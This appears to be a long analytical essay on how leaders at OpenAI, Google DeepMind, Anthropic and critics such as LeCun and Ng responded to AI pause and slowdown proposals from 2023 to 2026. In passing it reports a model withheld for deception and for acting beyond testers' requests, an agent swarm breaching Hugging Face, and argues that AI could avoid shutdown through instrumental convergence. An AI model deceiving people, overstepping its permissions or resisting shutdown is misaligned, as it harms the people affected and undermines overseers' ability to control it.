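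On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, above all at handling tasks without human help. Cancelling it meant giving up that improvement, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than the months without GPT-5 in 2023. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and withholding a trained model is the kind of caution Altman had defended at MIT. The company had also launched three other GPT-6 models that same month.

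## Google and DeepMind: Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis decline to pause

On 31 March 2023, about two weeks before Altman responded to the pause letter, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said he did not see how a pause could work without governments. Neither he nor Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab DeepMind, signed the letter, and Hassabis later argued that a pause could have made the AI race more dangerous. Unlike OpenAI, Google was training a new frontier model that spring, which a pause would have interrupted.

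### Pichai's answer

In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork, Pichai told hosts Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that he did not agree with every detail of the letter but thought "the spirit of it is worth being out there". When Roose asked whether Google would pause, Pichai said it was unclear to him how anyone would do that. Roose suggested emailing Google's engineers to tell them to take six months off. Pichai replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

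Roose called this a collective action problem. Every lab might be better off if they all stopped, but a lab that stops alone falls behind. Pichai was right that Google could not have solved this by itself. Google was already behind OpenAI, which would have been free to continue if only Google had paused.

But the letter called for a pause by "all key actors", not Google alone, and for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one. Pichai's reason for declining was therefore close to the letter's own fallback plan. Yet he did not say that Google would stop if its rivals did, or that he would welcome a moratorium. In *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, Mollman (2023) described him as agreeing with the need for regulation but not for a moratorium.

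Earlier in the interview, Newton had asked which law Pichai would want passed in the next six months. Pichai started with privacy, added that existing rules in fields such as health care would also apply to AI, and worried that lawmakers would be too specific while the technology was changing so fast. He saw some sense in developers knowing what other developers were doing, but thought this would be hard to arrange globally. Such knowledge would have helped with a pause, because no lab will stop for long unless it can see that the others have stopped too. The other ideas in his appeal to governments would not have limited anyone's training runs.

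Pichai also brought up the Asilomar conference, the precedent that the Future of Life Institute cited in its FAQ the same day. He described it as leading experts meeting to think about voluntary frameworks. He did not mention that the biologists had first halted some of their experiments, the step the letter's drafters wanted AI developers to copy.

Pichai did not put a number on the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but said it was within the "spectrum of possibilities". He thought progress might stall after another two generations of models or might go very far within two years. He took hope from the number of people who were already worried, and said much the same in an interview for CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* This is an odd source of comfort for someone in his position, because early worry helps only if developers act on it, and he was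 declining the worried people's most specific request. He correctly guessed that many of the letter's backers saw it mainly as a way to start a conversation, as Tegmark and Musk later confirmed.

### Hassabis's objections

Hassabis gave a longer explanation to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours. In Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), Hassabis says he did not sign because "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He asks who would have stopped, apart from the signatories, and who would have monitored them. He thinks a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China.

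The question about monitoring was a good one, since the letter called for a verifiable pause without naming anybody to verify it. The question about who would have stopped is weaker, because most signatories had no large training run to stop and the letter was an appeal to people like Hassabis who did. If he had signed, the head of one of the two or three most important labs would have been on the list, and other lab leaders would have found it harder to say that nobody important was willing to stop.

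The book came out three years after the letter, and Hassabis may have refined his reasons in the meantime. But his reasons are consistent with what Pichai said the week the letter was published. Both men objected to how a pause would work but did not dismiss the danger. Hassabis signed the extinction statement two months after the letter, partly to counter the idea that there was no risk.

Hassabis also raised an objection that Pichai had not. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI development during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer in a parent's garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. Hassabis said the race was already "insane", but there was some hope while it had only a few leaders who all knew one another. After a moratorium, he said, the world would be at the mercy of "random actors".

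### The hardware overhang

Hassabis was describing what researchers call a hardware overhang: computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. The argument goes like this:

1. The largest model a lab can train depends on how much computing power it can afford.
2. A ban on large training runs does not stop chipmakers from improving their chips, so a dollar buys more computing power every year.
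3. While the ban lasts, the largest model that labs *could* train therefore grows, but the largest model that exists does not.
4. When the ban ends, a lab can jump straight to the new maximum and skip the models in between. Researchers lose the chance to study those models and find problems while they are still fairly small.
5. The cost of matching the old frontier has also fallen, so more people can afford to do it.

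The fourth step is about sudden jumps and the fifth about the number of competitors. Hassabis's programmer in the garage belongs to the fifth.

How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. If computing power per dollar grows by a fraction *g* each year, after *t* years a fixed budget buys (1 + *g*)^*t* times as much. The table uses three assumed growth rates because the ten-year result is very sensitive to the rate.

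| Assumed growth per year | After six months | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.14 times | 1.7 times | 14 times |
| 50% | 1.22 times | 2.3 times | 58 times |
| 100% | 1.41 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |

If computing power per dollar grew 30% a year, a lab that waited six months, the minimum the letter asked for, could train a model with 14% more compute for the same money. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every year, the gain would be 41%. Over the ten years in Hassabis's example, those growth rates would let the lab use between 14 and about 1,000 times as much compute, which would be a leap into the unknown.

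His garage example is an exaggeration even ten years out, if only chips improve. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 30% a year, the price of the same training would fall to about $7 million in a decade and to $5,000, roughly the price of a very good home computer, in about 38 years.

Better algorithms could make up the difference. If researchers also cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, the cost would fall to $5,000 in a little over seven years. Hassabis assumed that everything except AI would carry on as normal, but a moratorium strict enough to stop AI research would stop much of this progress too. The letter, however, allowed research below the GPT-4 line to continue, so the labs could have kept improving their algorithms.

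If both kinds of progress continued at these rates, the cost of a GPT-4 would fall by about half in six months. A few more well-funded companies could then afford one, but no hobbyists could. So for a six-month pause, the argument supports only the modest claim that the companies behind would catch up while the leaders stood still. Google was one of the companies behind, at least in its public products.

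A lab could also buy more chips during the pause and start a much larger run on the day it ended. That would be a bigger jump than 14%, but in 2023 it would not have skipped many intermediate models. OpenAI took more than a year after the letter to announce that it was training GPT-4's successor, so a six-month pause might have deprived researchers of one intermediate model.

Supporters of a longer pause can reply that cheap hardware will arrive with or without one, so the programmer in the garage would eventually get that computer. A pause makes this worse only if the leading labs would otherwise have used the time to build defences, or to understand dangerous systems well enough to protect people from them. If they would have used it mainly to build more dangerous systems, which the programmer could then copy, a pause might help.

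Chip progress also depends partly on demand from the labs. A long ban on large training runs would make new chip factories less attractive to investors, so the overhang would grow more slowly than in the table. This reply is weak for a six-month pause, because chipmakers plan years ahead and companies also need chips to run their existing models.

The most practical reply is that governments could end a pause in stages. If regulators raised the limit on training compute gradually, no lab could use all the computing power built up during the pause on one enormous run. Regulators would have to know who owned large amounts of computing power, and the pause letter called for overseeing and tracking it. Staged limits would prevent a sudden jump in capability but do much less about AI development on home computers, since no regulator can watch them all.

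### What Google did during the six months

Google began opening Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, to the public on 21 March 2023, the day before the date on the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai told employees to expect a lot of feedback and promised to "keep iterating and improving". Ten days later on the podcast, he compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He said it ran on one of Google's smaller models because the company wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable one before releasing it.

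This was caution about release, like OpenAI's six months of testing. In the same interview, Pichai said Google was "going to be training fast" and would soon move Bard to its more capable PaLM models. He denied having personally declared the "code red" over ChatGPT that the New York Times had reported, but confirmed he was asking teams to move with urgency. The move to PaLM would not have broken the letter's terms, since Google had trained those models the year before. A week after the podcast, Meyer (2023) reported in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear* that Google would also build language models into its search engine.

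On 20 April, less than a month after the letter's date, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. In *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft*, an interview recorded shortly afterwards, The Verge questioned Pichai about the reorganisation and his ambitions for Google. The merger did not itself go against the letter, which concerned training runs. But Google was bringing its best researchers together to build larger models, and it would have had less reason to hurry if it had been preparing to slow down.

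Google's training of Gemini conflicted most clearly with the letter. On 10 May, seven weeks into the six-month pause that the drafters had requested, Google said at its developer conference that the model was still in training. Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December and reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had used. The company held Ultra back until February 2024 for further safety checks.

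Gemini was therefore the kind of project the letter was meant to stop, at least if "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to what a model can do. A pause would have delayed Google's main attempt to catch up with OpenAI. Pichai told Bloomberg in June that it was "a competitive moment" and that Google was better placed for AI than it had been for the move to mobile phones, according to Pastis (2023).

This casts some doubt on the idea that a lack of coordination was the only obstacle to a pause, though it does not make Pichai's and Hassabis's arguments wrong. Pichai had argued that Google could not usefully stop while others continued. Two weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Nobody had verified his claim, but Google had an obvious opening to propose a mutual commitment, and there is no public sign that it did.

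### Hassabis's support for a slowdown in 2026

In a June 2026 talk, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A month later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He had earlier complained that no organisation of this kind existed for AI.

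Under this plan, labs would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger became serious enough. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he had briefed the White House and other lab leaders and hoped the body could be working before the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised the proposal.

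Musk quickly joined Altman in backing Amodei's September call for slower development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis also backed it within a day. He wrote on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

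Hassabis's support committed Google to less than it would have a few months earlier. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026) reports that he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August to concentrate on Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, and that Google DeepMind would no longer have a separate chief executive. Pichai and the managers under him would now decide whether to slow Google's training runs.

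Hassabis's earlier objections to a pause had been only partly met. He had asked who would stop, and by September the heads of several leading labs had said publicly that they favoured slowing down. This was a change from 2023, but their statements did not bind them. Hassabis had also asked who would monitor a pause. He now proposed a new body, but its main job would be to test finished models before release, and his essay did not explain how it would check whether a lab had slowed its training.

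China remained the largest gap in Hassabis's plan. The proposed rules would apply to any frontier model in the American market, including foreign ones, but a Chinese lab could avoid them by staying out of that market. Hassabis hoped that starting in America would lead to shared international standards, but Chinese labs were still advancing. The Fortune (2026) newsletter that covered the growing support for his plan also covered Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that had "shocked the world".

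The overhang argument had, if anything, become stronger, because labs now released new models far more often than in 2023 and a six-month halt would skip more intermediate models. A slowdown would avoid some of this problem because labs would keep training and studying new models, only at longer intervals. This may be why Hassabis could support a slowdown while still objecting to a moratorium, though his essay does not mention the overhang.

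The more important change was probably in how he saw the danger. He told Axios that recent AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots", and that within 18 months open-source models that no government could control could pose the same risks, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones. In his essay he wrote that people could solve the technical problems only if they gave themselves enough time, and that they were not.

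## Anthropic: from no pause in 2023 to a call for slower progress in 2026

Anthropic, the lab that Dario Amodei founded with other former OpenAI researchers, seems to have published no reply to the pause letter in the spring of 2023. Amodei did not sign it, and the lab had explained two weeks before the letter's date why it thought it had to build frontier models. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions, but it gave up most of that promise in February 2026. Seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, but said the idea had "made little sense" in 2023.

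### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Other companies were also slow to respond. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted on 30 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said little. But Anthropic's reasoning is on record in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dated 8 March. The company wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It gave four reasons for building large models anyway:

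- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers would need such systems to study them.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow a written set of principles.
- Safety methods might behave differently as models grow.
- If large models turned out to be very dangerous, the world would need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expected to get only from large models.

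These are reasons to have a frontier model, but not to build the next one immediately. A lab could accept all four and still spend six months studying its existing models. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, Anthropic had shown some restraint by using it for safety research before offering it to the public.

Anthropic also wrote that it "might prefer" progress slow enough for the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. It described a "near-pessimistic" scenario in which the right course might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic said the signs of such a scenario could be hard to spot, so it was necessary to act as if the scenario might be real until there was enough evidence against it. Taken literally, this comes close to an argument for the pause letter, but Anthropic concluded that it should gather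 evidence about which scenario it was in.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the post, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a related accusation that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe it would release only "second-best" models, then released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

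At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Amodei gave three reasons for building powerful AI despite its dangers. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) argued that the benefits could be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI.

He also told the senators that, by his estimate, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. These figures imply combined growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. He therefore urged Congress to write policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years.

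Amodei wanted to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He said the tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". So within four months of the pause letter, he had accepted a slowdown in principle, as long as it resulted from models failing tests rather than from a fixed date.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

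Anthropic turned this idea into a company rule on 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months would have ended. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at level 2, which meant it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

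Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model just under the trigger at one test could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level before the next.

If a model triggered a test, Anthropic was to follow these steps:

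1. If the protections for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.
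5. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

Anthropic kept these decisions inside the company. The chief executive and the head of information security would be among those considering deletion, and the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. A designated staff member would report to the board every quarter. The pause letter had called for outside audits and, if necessary, a government moratorium.

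In other ways Anthropic's rule was stricter than the letter. It had no time limit, and it covered better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The one exception was that Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

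### How Anthropic loosened the commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Several details had changed by then, and the main commitment changed in February 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the revisions.

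| Version | Main changes relevant to a pause |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Broader assessments replace fixed tests; Anthropic drops the sixfold margin and allows six months instead of three between full assessments |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
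| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, separating Anthropic's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may consider a pause even where it has not promised one |

Anthropic based the 2026 rewrite on the collective action problem that Pichai had pointed to in March 2023. It added that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

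Two promises to delay remained, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay its own until it matches them.

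Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the letter's drafters feared and the one in which a voluntary pause is hardest. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is much weaker than its 2023 commitment, which it could have justified loosening only if a reckless actor were about to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between keeping and breaking it. The company can fairly reply that leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have misled people.

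### Amodei's statements before September 2026

In a 2025 interview, Amodei said he was not at all an advocate of pausing the technology and that stopping it was "just not possible". He argued that America's adversaries would carry on and that even the slightest proposal for restraint put "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. The second reason is an unusually frank account of commercial pressure, but it does not show that a pause would be a bad idea.

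In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in the debate in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He thought much stronger action might eventually be warranted, but only with better evidence of imminent danger than existed then.

On 4 June, Anthropic went further in a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. It wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company thought was missing.

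The Internet Governance Project (IGP) compared the post to the 2023 letter and was unimpressed by both. Anthropic had promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. IGP replied that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit to such systems, rather than working out what to build. This objection is serious for a global pause, but weaker for one among a few American labs under the same government.

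That month Amodei also dropped his preference for light regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties and for government power to block dangerous releases, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. He said Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had shown beyond doubt that AI was now strategically important.

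### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

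The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in July, which Amodei described as the work of a swarm of agents. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps:

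1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

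Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that the second step would need a narrow exemption from US antitrust law. The outside reviewers would get desks, badges and laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman agreed with the essay the same day. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, wrote that the two men rarely agree on anything and that this "feels big".

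Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

### Amodei's verdict on 2023

Ball's newsletter says that Amodei dismissed the pause letter as "premature". Amodei's own wording was a little different and arguably harsher. He linked to the letter and wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI, which people had floated as far back as 2023, "made little sense back then". He said the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?"

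He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

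His point about alignment research is valid but exaggerated. In March 2023, Anthropic listed dishonesty, flattery and a stated desire for power among the unwanted behaviours that models already displayed. Researchers therefore had something to study, although they could learn much less from a chatbot that says it wants power than from a swarm of agents that breaks into another company.

The pause letter's drafters wanted the time not only for research but also for labs to agree on safety protocols and for governments to speed up work on regulators, auditing and the tracking of computing power. Amodei had said in June that he thought early legislation was risky because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real threats. He said Anthropic had seen this with its own scaling policy, where requirements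 that barely mattered could easily take up 95% of the effort to comply.

This is a good argument against writing detailed safety requirements too early, but a much weaker one against building institutions. Evaluators could have worked inside the labs in 2023, and lawyers could have drafted an antitrust exemption without waiting for a dangerous model. Governments could also have started working out how to verify a slowdown in another country. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there were still no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of outside review it wanted for its risk reports. Three years of practice on less dangerous models might have produced some of these.

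Amodei's testimony supports this view. In July 2023 he told senators to prepare for the technology of two to three years later, and the Hugging Face breach came three years after the hearing. At the hearing he also asked for mandatory testing, but Anthropic then settled on transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing again and said he feared that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. He added that it had been hard to persuade policymakers to do anything in the earlier years, and that transparency had felt like all that was possible.

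It was not too early in 2023 to prepare for the slowdown Amodei wanted in 2026, but none of this proves that labs should have paused then. Governments could have built these institutions while training continued, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the work would take longer than six months. Amodei may also be right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

### The six-week delay

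In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed that developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly labs could use a new model to build the next.

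Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

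After training any model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of these measures. In the model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue during it. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

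| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The difference between delaying one training run and slowing research as a whole is more certain. Because of that difference, Anthropic's delay could hurt the company without giving the world much more time.

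Lifland welcomed the waiting period but wanted a full pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. The statistician Olle Häggström was much less polite. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

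### Evidence and incentives

Amodei's view of a halt has hardly changed since 2025, but he has changed his mind about a coordinated slowdown, citing real and recent evidence. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of concrete danger that he had said in January had not yet appeared. His reasoning also fits Anthropic's position of March 2023, that the worst problems might appear only in advanced models and that a halt might then be necessary. A sympathetic reader can say that he waited for evidence and acted once he had it.

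Anthropic's commercial position had changed too. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Part 2 appeared.

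A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking of AI companies, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But competitive advantage does not explain Anthropic's position in 2023 very well. Anthropic had no model on the market more powerful than GPT-4 then, so the pause proposed in the letter would have let it catch up with OpenAI. If Amodei had cared only about his company's rank, he would have had good reason to sign.

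Karpf's point about the evaluators was stronger. He wrote that bank supervisors get their power from the law, whereas evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill, and may hope to work there, could end up like Enron's auditors. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair, because Amodei had already called in June for the government to be able to block releases, and he extended this to training in Part 2.

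Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further and that AI companies should remain liable for harm. He objected more to Anthropic's "race to the top", the theory that a successful and careful lab pushes others to copy its safety practices. He argued that a leading lab also pushes others to build more powerful systems, and that Anthropic's standards were not good enough to make up for that. Amodei conceded in Part 2 that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

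Evidence and incentives probably both contributed, but both favored a slowdown in September 2026, so we can't tell from Anthropic's call for one how much each mattered. The six-week delay is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its competitors. A harder test would come if Anthropic built a model that could automate AI research while its rivals were well behind. Its own policy would then require it to delay until it could make a strong case for safety, and every week of waiting would shrink its lead.

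## Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun: the case that the warnings were hype

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun rejected both documents. Altman, Pichai and Amodei had not agreed to pause either, but they accepted that AI might be catastrophic, whereas Ng and LeCun thought people were exaggerating the danger. They argued against the pause on 7 April 2023 in an online discussion, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*, which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. Ng had helped start Google Brain and ran DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

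Ng and LeCun both acknowledged that AI already had problems, including bias, false statements and toxic language. Ng wanted more safety research, auditing and transparency. But he thought a model better than GPT-4 would help many people, for instance in education and health care, and that a pause would delay those benefits.

### Regulating products instead of research

LeCun first responded to the pause letter by saying it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft. But he thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make technology safer.

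LeCun compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church had feared that printing would destroy society, and in a sense it did, since Europe had religious wars for a couple of centuries. But printing also spread science and the Enlightenment. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater.

But Europe recovered from its religious wars, whereas the most worried signatories feared an accident from which nobody would recover. The history of printing doesn't show whether such an accident is possible.

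LeCun's distinction between research and products also supported his case less than he thought. In the same discussion, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company no longer published how its models worked. The letter did not seek to pause research below GPT-4's level, so by his own classification it was mostly about products. The remaining dispute was whether a regulator should be able to intervene during training or only at release. Drug regulators, one of LeCun's own examples, intervene early, since a company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach also happened before any release, so a regulator limited to released products would have had no authority over it.

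Someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause. LeCun answered that developers should stop a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that this would not justify a ban on AI research.

### Seat belts before the car

LeCun also thought it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody had a blueprint for it. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Ng thought AGI might be 50 years away and could not see how a half-year pause would help when another 49 and a half years of work would follow.

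This was their best argument against the pause itself, and Amodei made much the same one in 2026. Researchers would probably have achieved little in six months of safety work on a system nobody could describe.

It is a much weaker argument against worrying. Carmakers could learn from crashes because each crash killed only a few people. If the first serious failure of a superhuman system could be irreversible, developers need some protection before it happens. They can also take precautions that don't depend on the system's design, such as securing their labs and agreeing who may stop a training run.

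LeCun's seat-belt argument is also hard to reconcile with his confidence that future systems would be easy to control, because nobody can be sure of that without knowing how those systems will work.

### Fluency and intelligence

LeCun thought ChatGPT had misled people because they take fluent language as a sign of intelligence. He said a language model had trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had a level-five car, which can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and no robot could clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher. Ng, who had worked on the dishwasher problem, admitted he had been too optimistic about it and about self-driving cars.

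This is a fair point about how inefficiently machines learn, but inefficient learning doesn't limit what they can do on a computer. A system doesn't need hands to break into computers, and most of the other dangers that signatories had named, from propaganda to lost office jobs, don't require them either.

LeCun still makes the argument. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) quotes him asking why systems can pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads when there are still no domestic robots or self-driving cars. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, so his point about self-driving cars holds only for cars that can drive anywhere. In 2023 his examples of tasks that were easy for machines were chess and writing text. By 2026 they were law exams, Olympiad mathematics and writing code, while the household chores he gave as examples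 of hard tasks had hardly changed.

### Motives and objectives

LeCun said that people who fear an AI takeover are attributing a human motive to machines. In a *Scientific American* article four years earlier, he and Tony Zador had argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species. Solitary animals have no such drive, and LeCun saw no reason why machines would have one unless somebody built it in.

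The usual reply is that a machine could be dangerous without any drive to dominate, just as humans have driven many species to extinction without any wish to rule them. Whatever the machine's goal, it will often be better able to achieve it if it gathers resources, avoids being switched off and gets round obstacles. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

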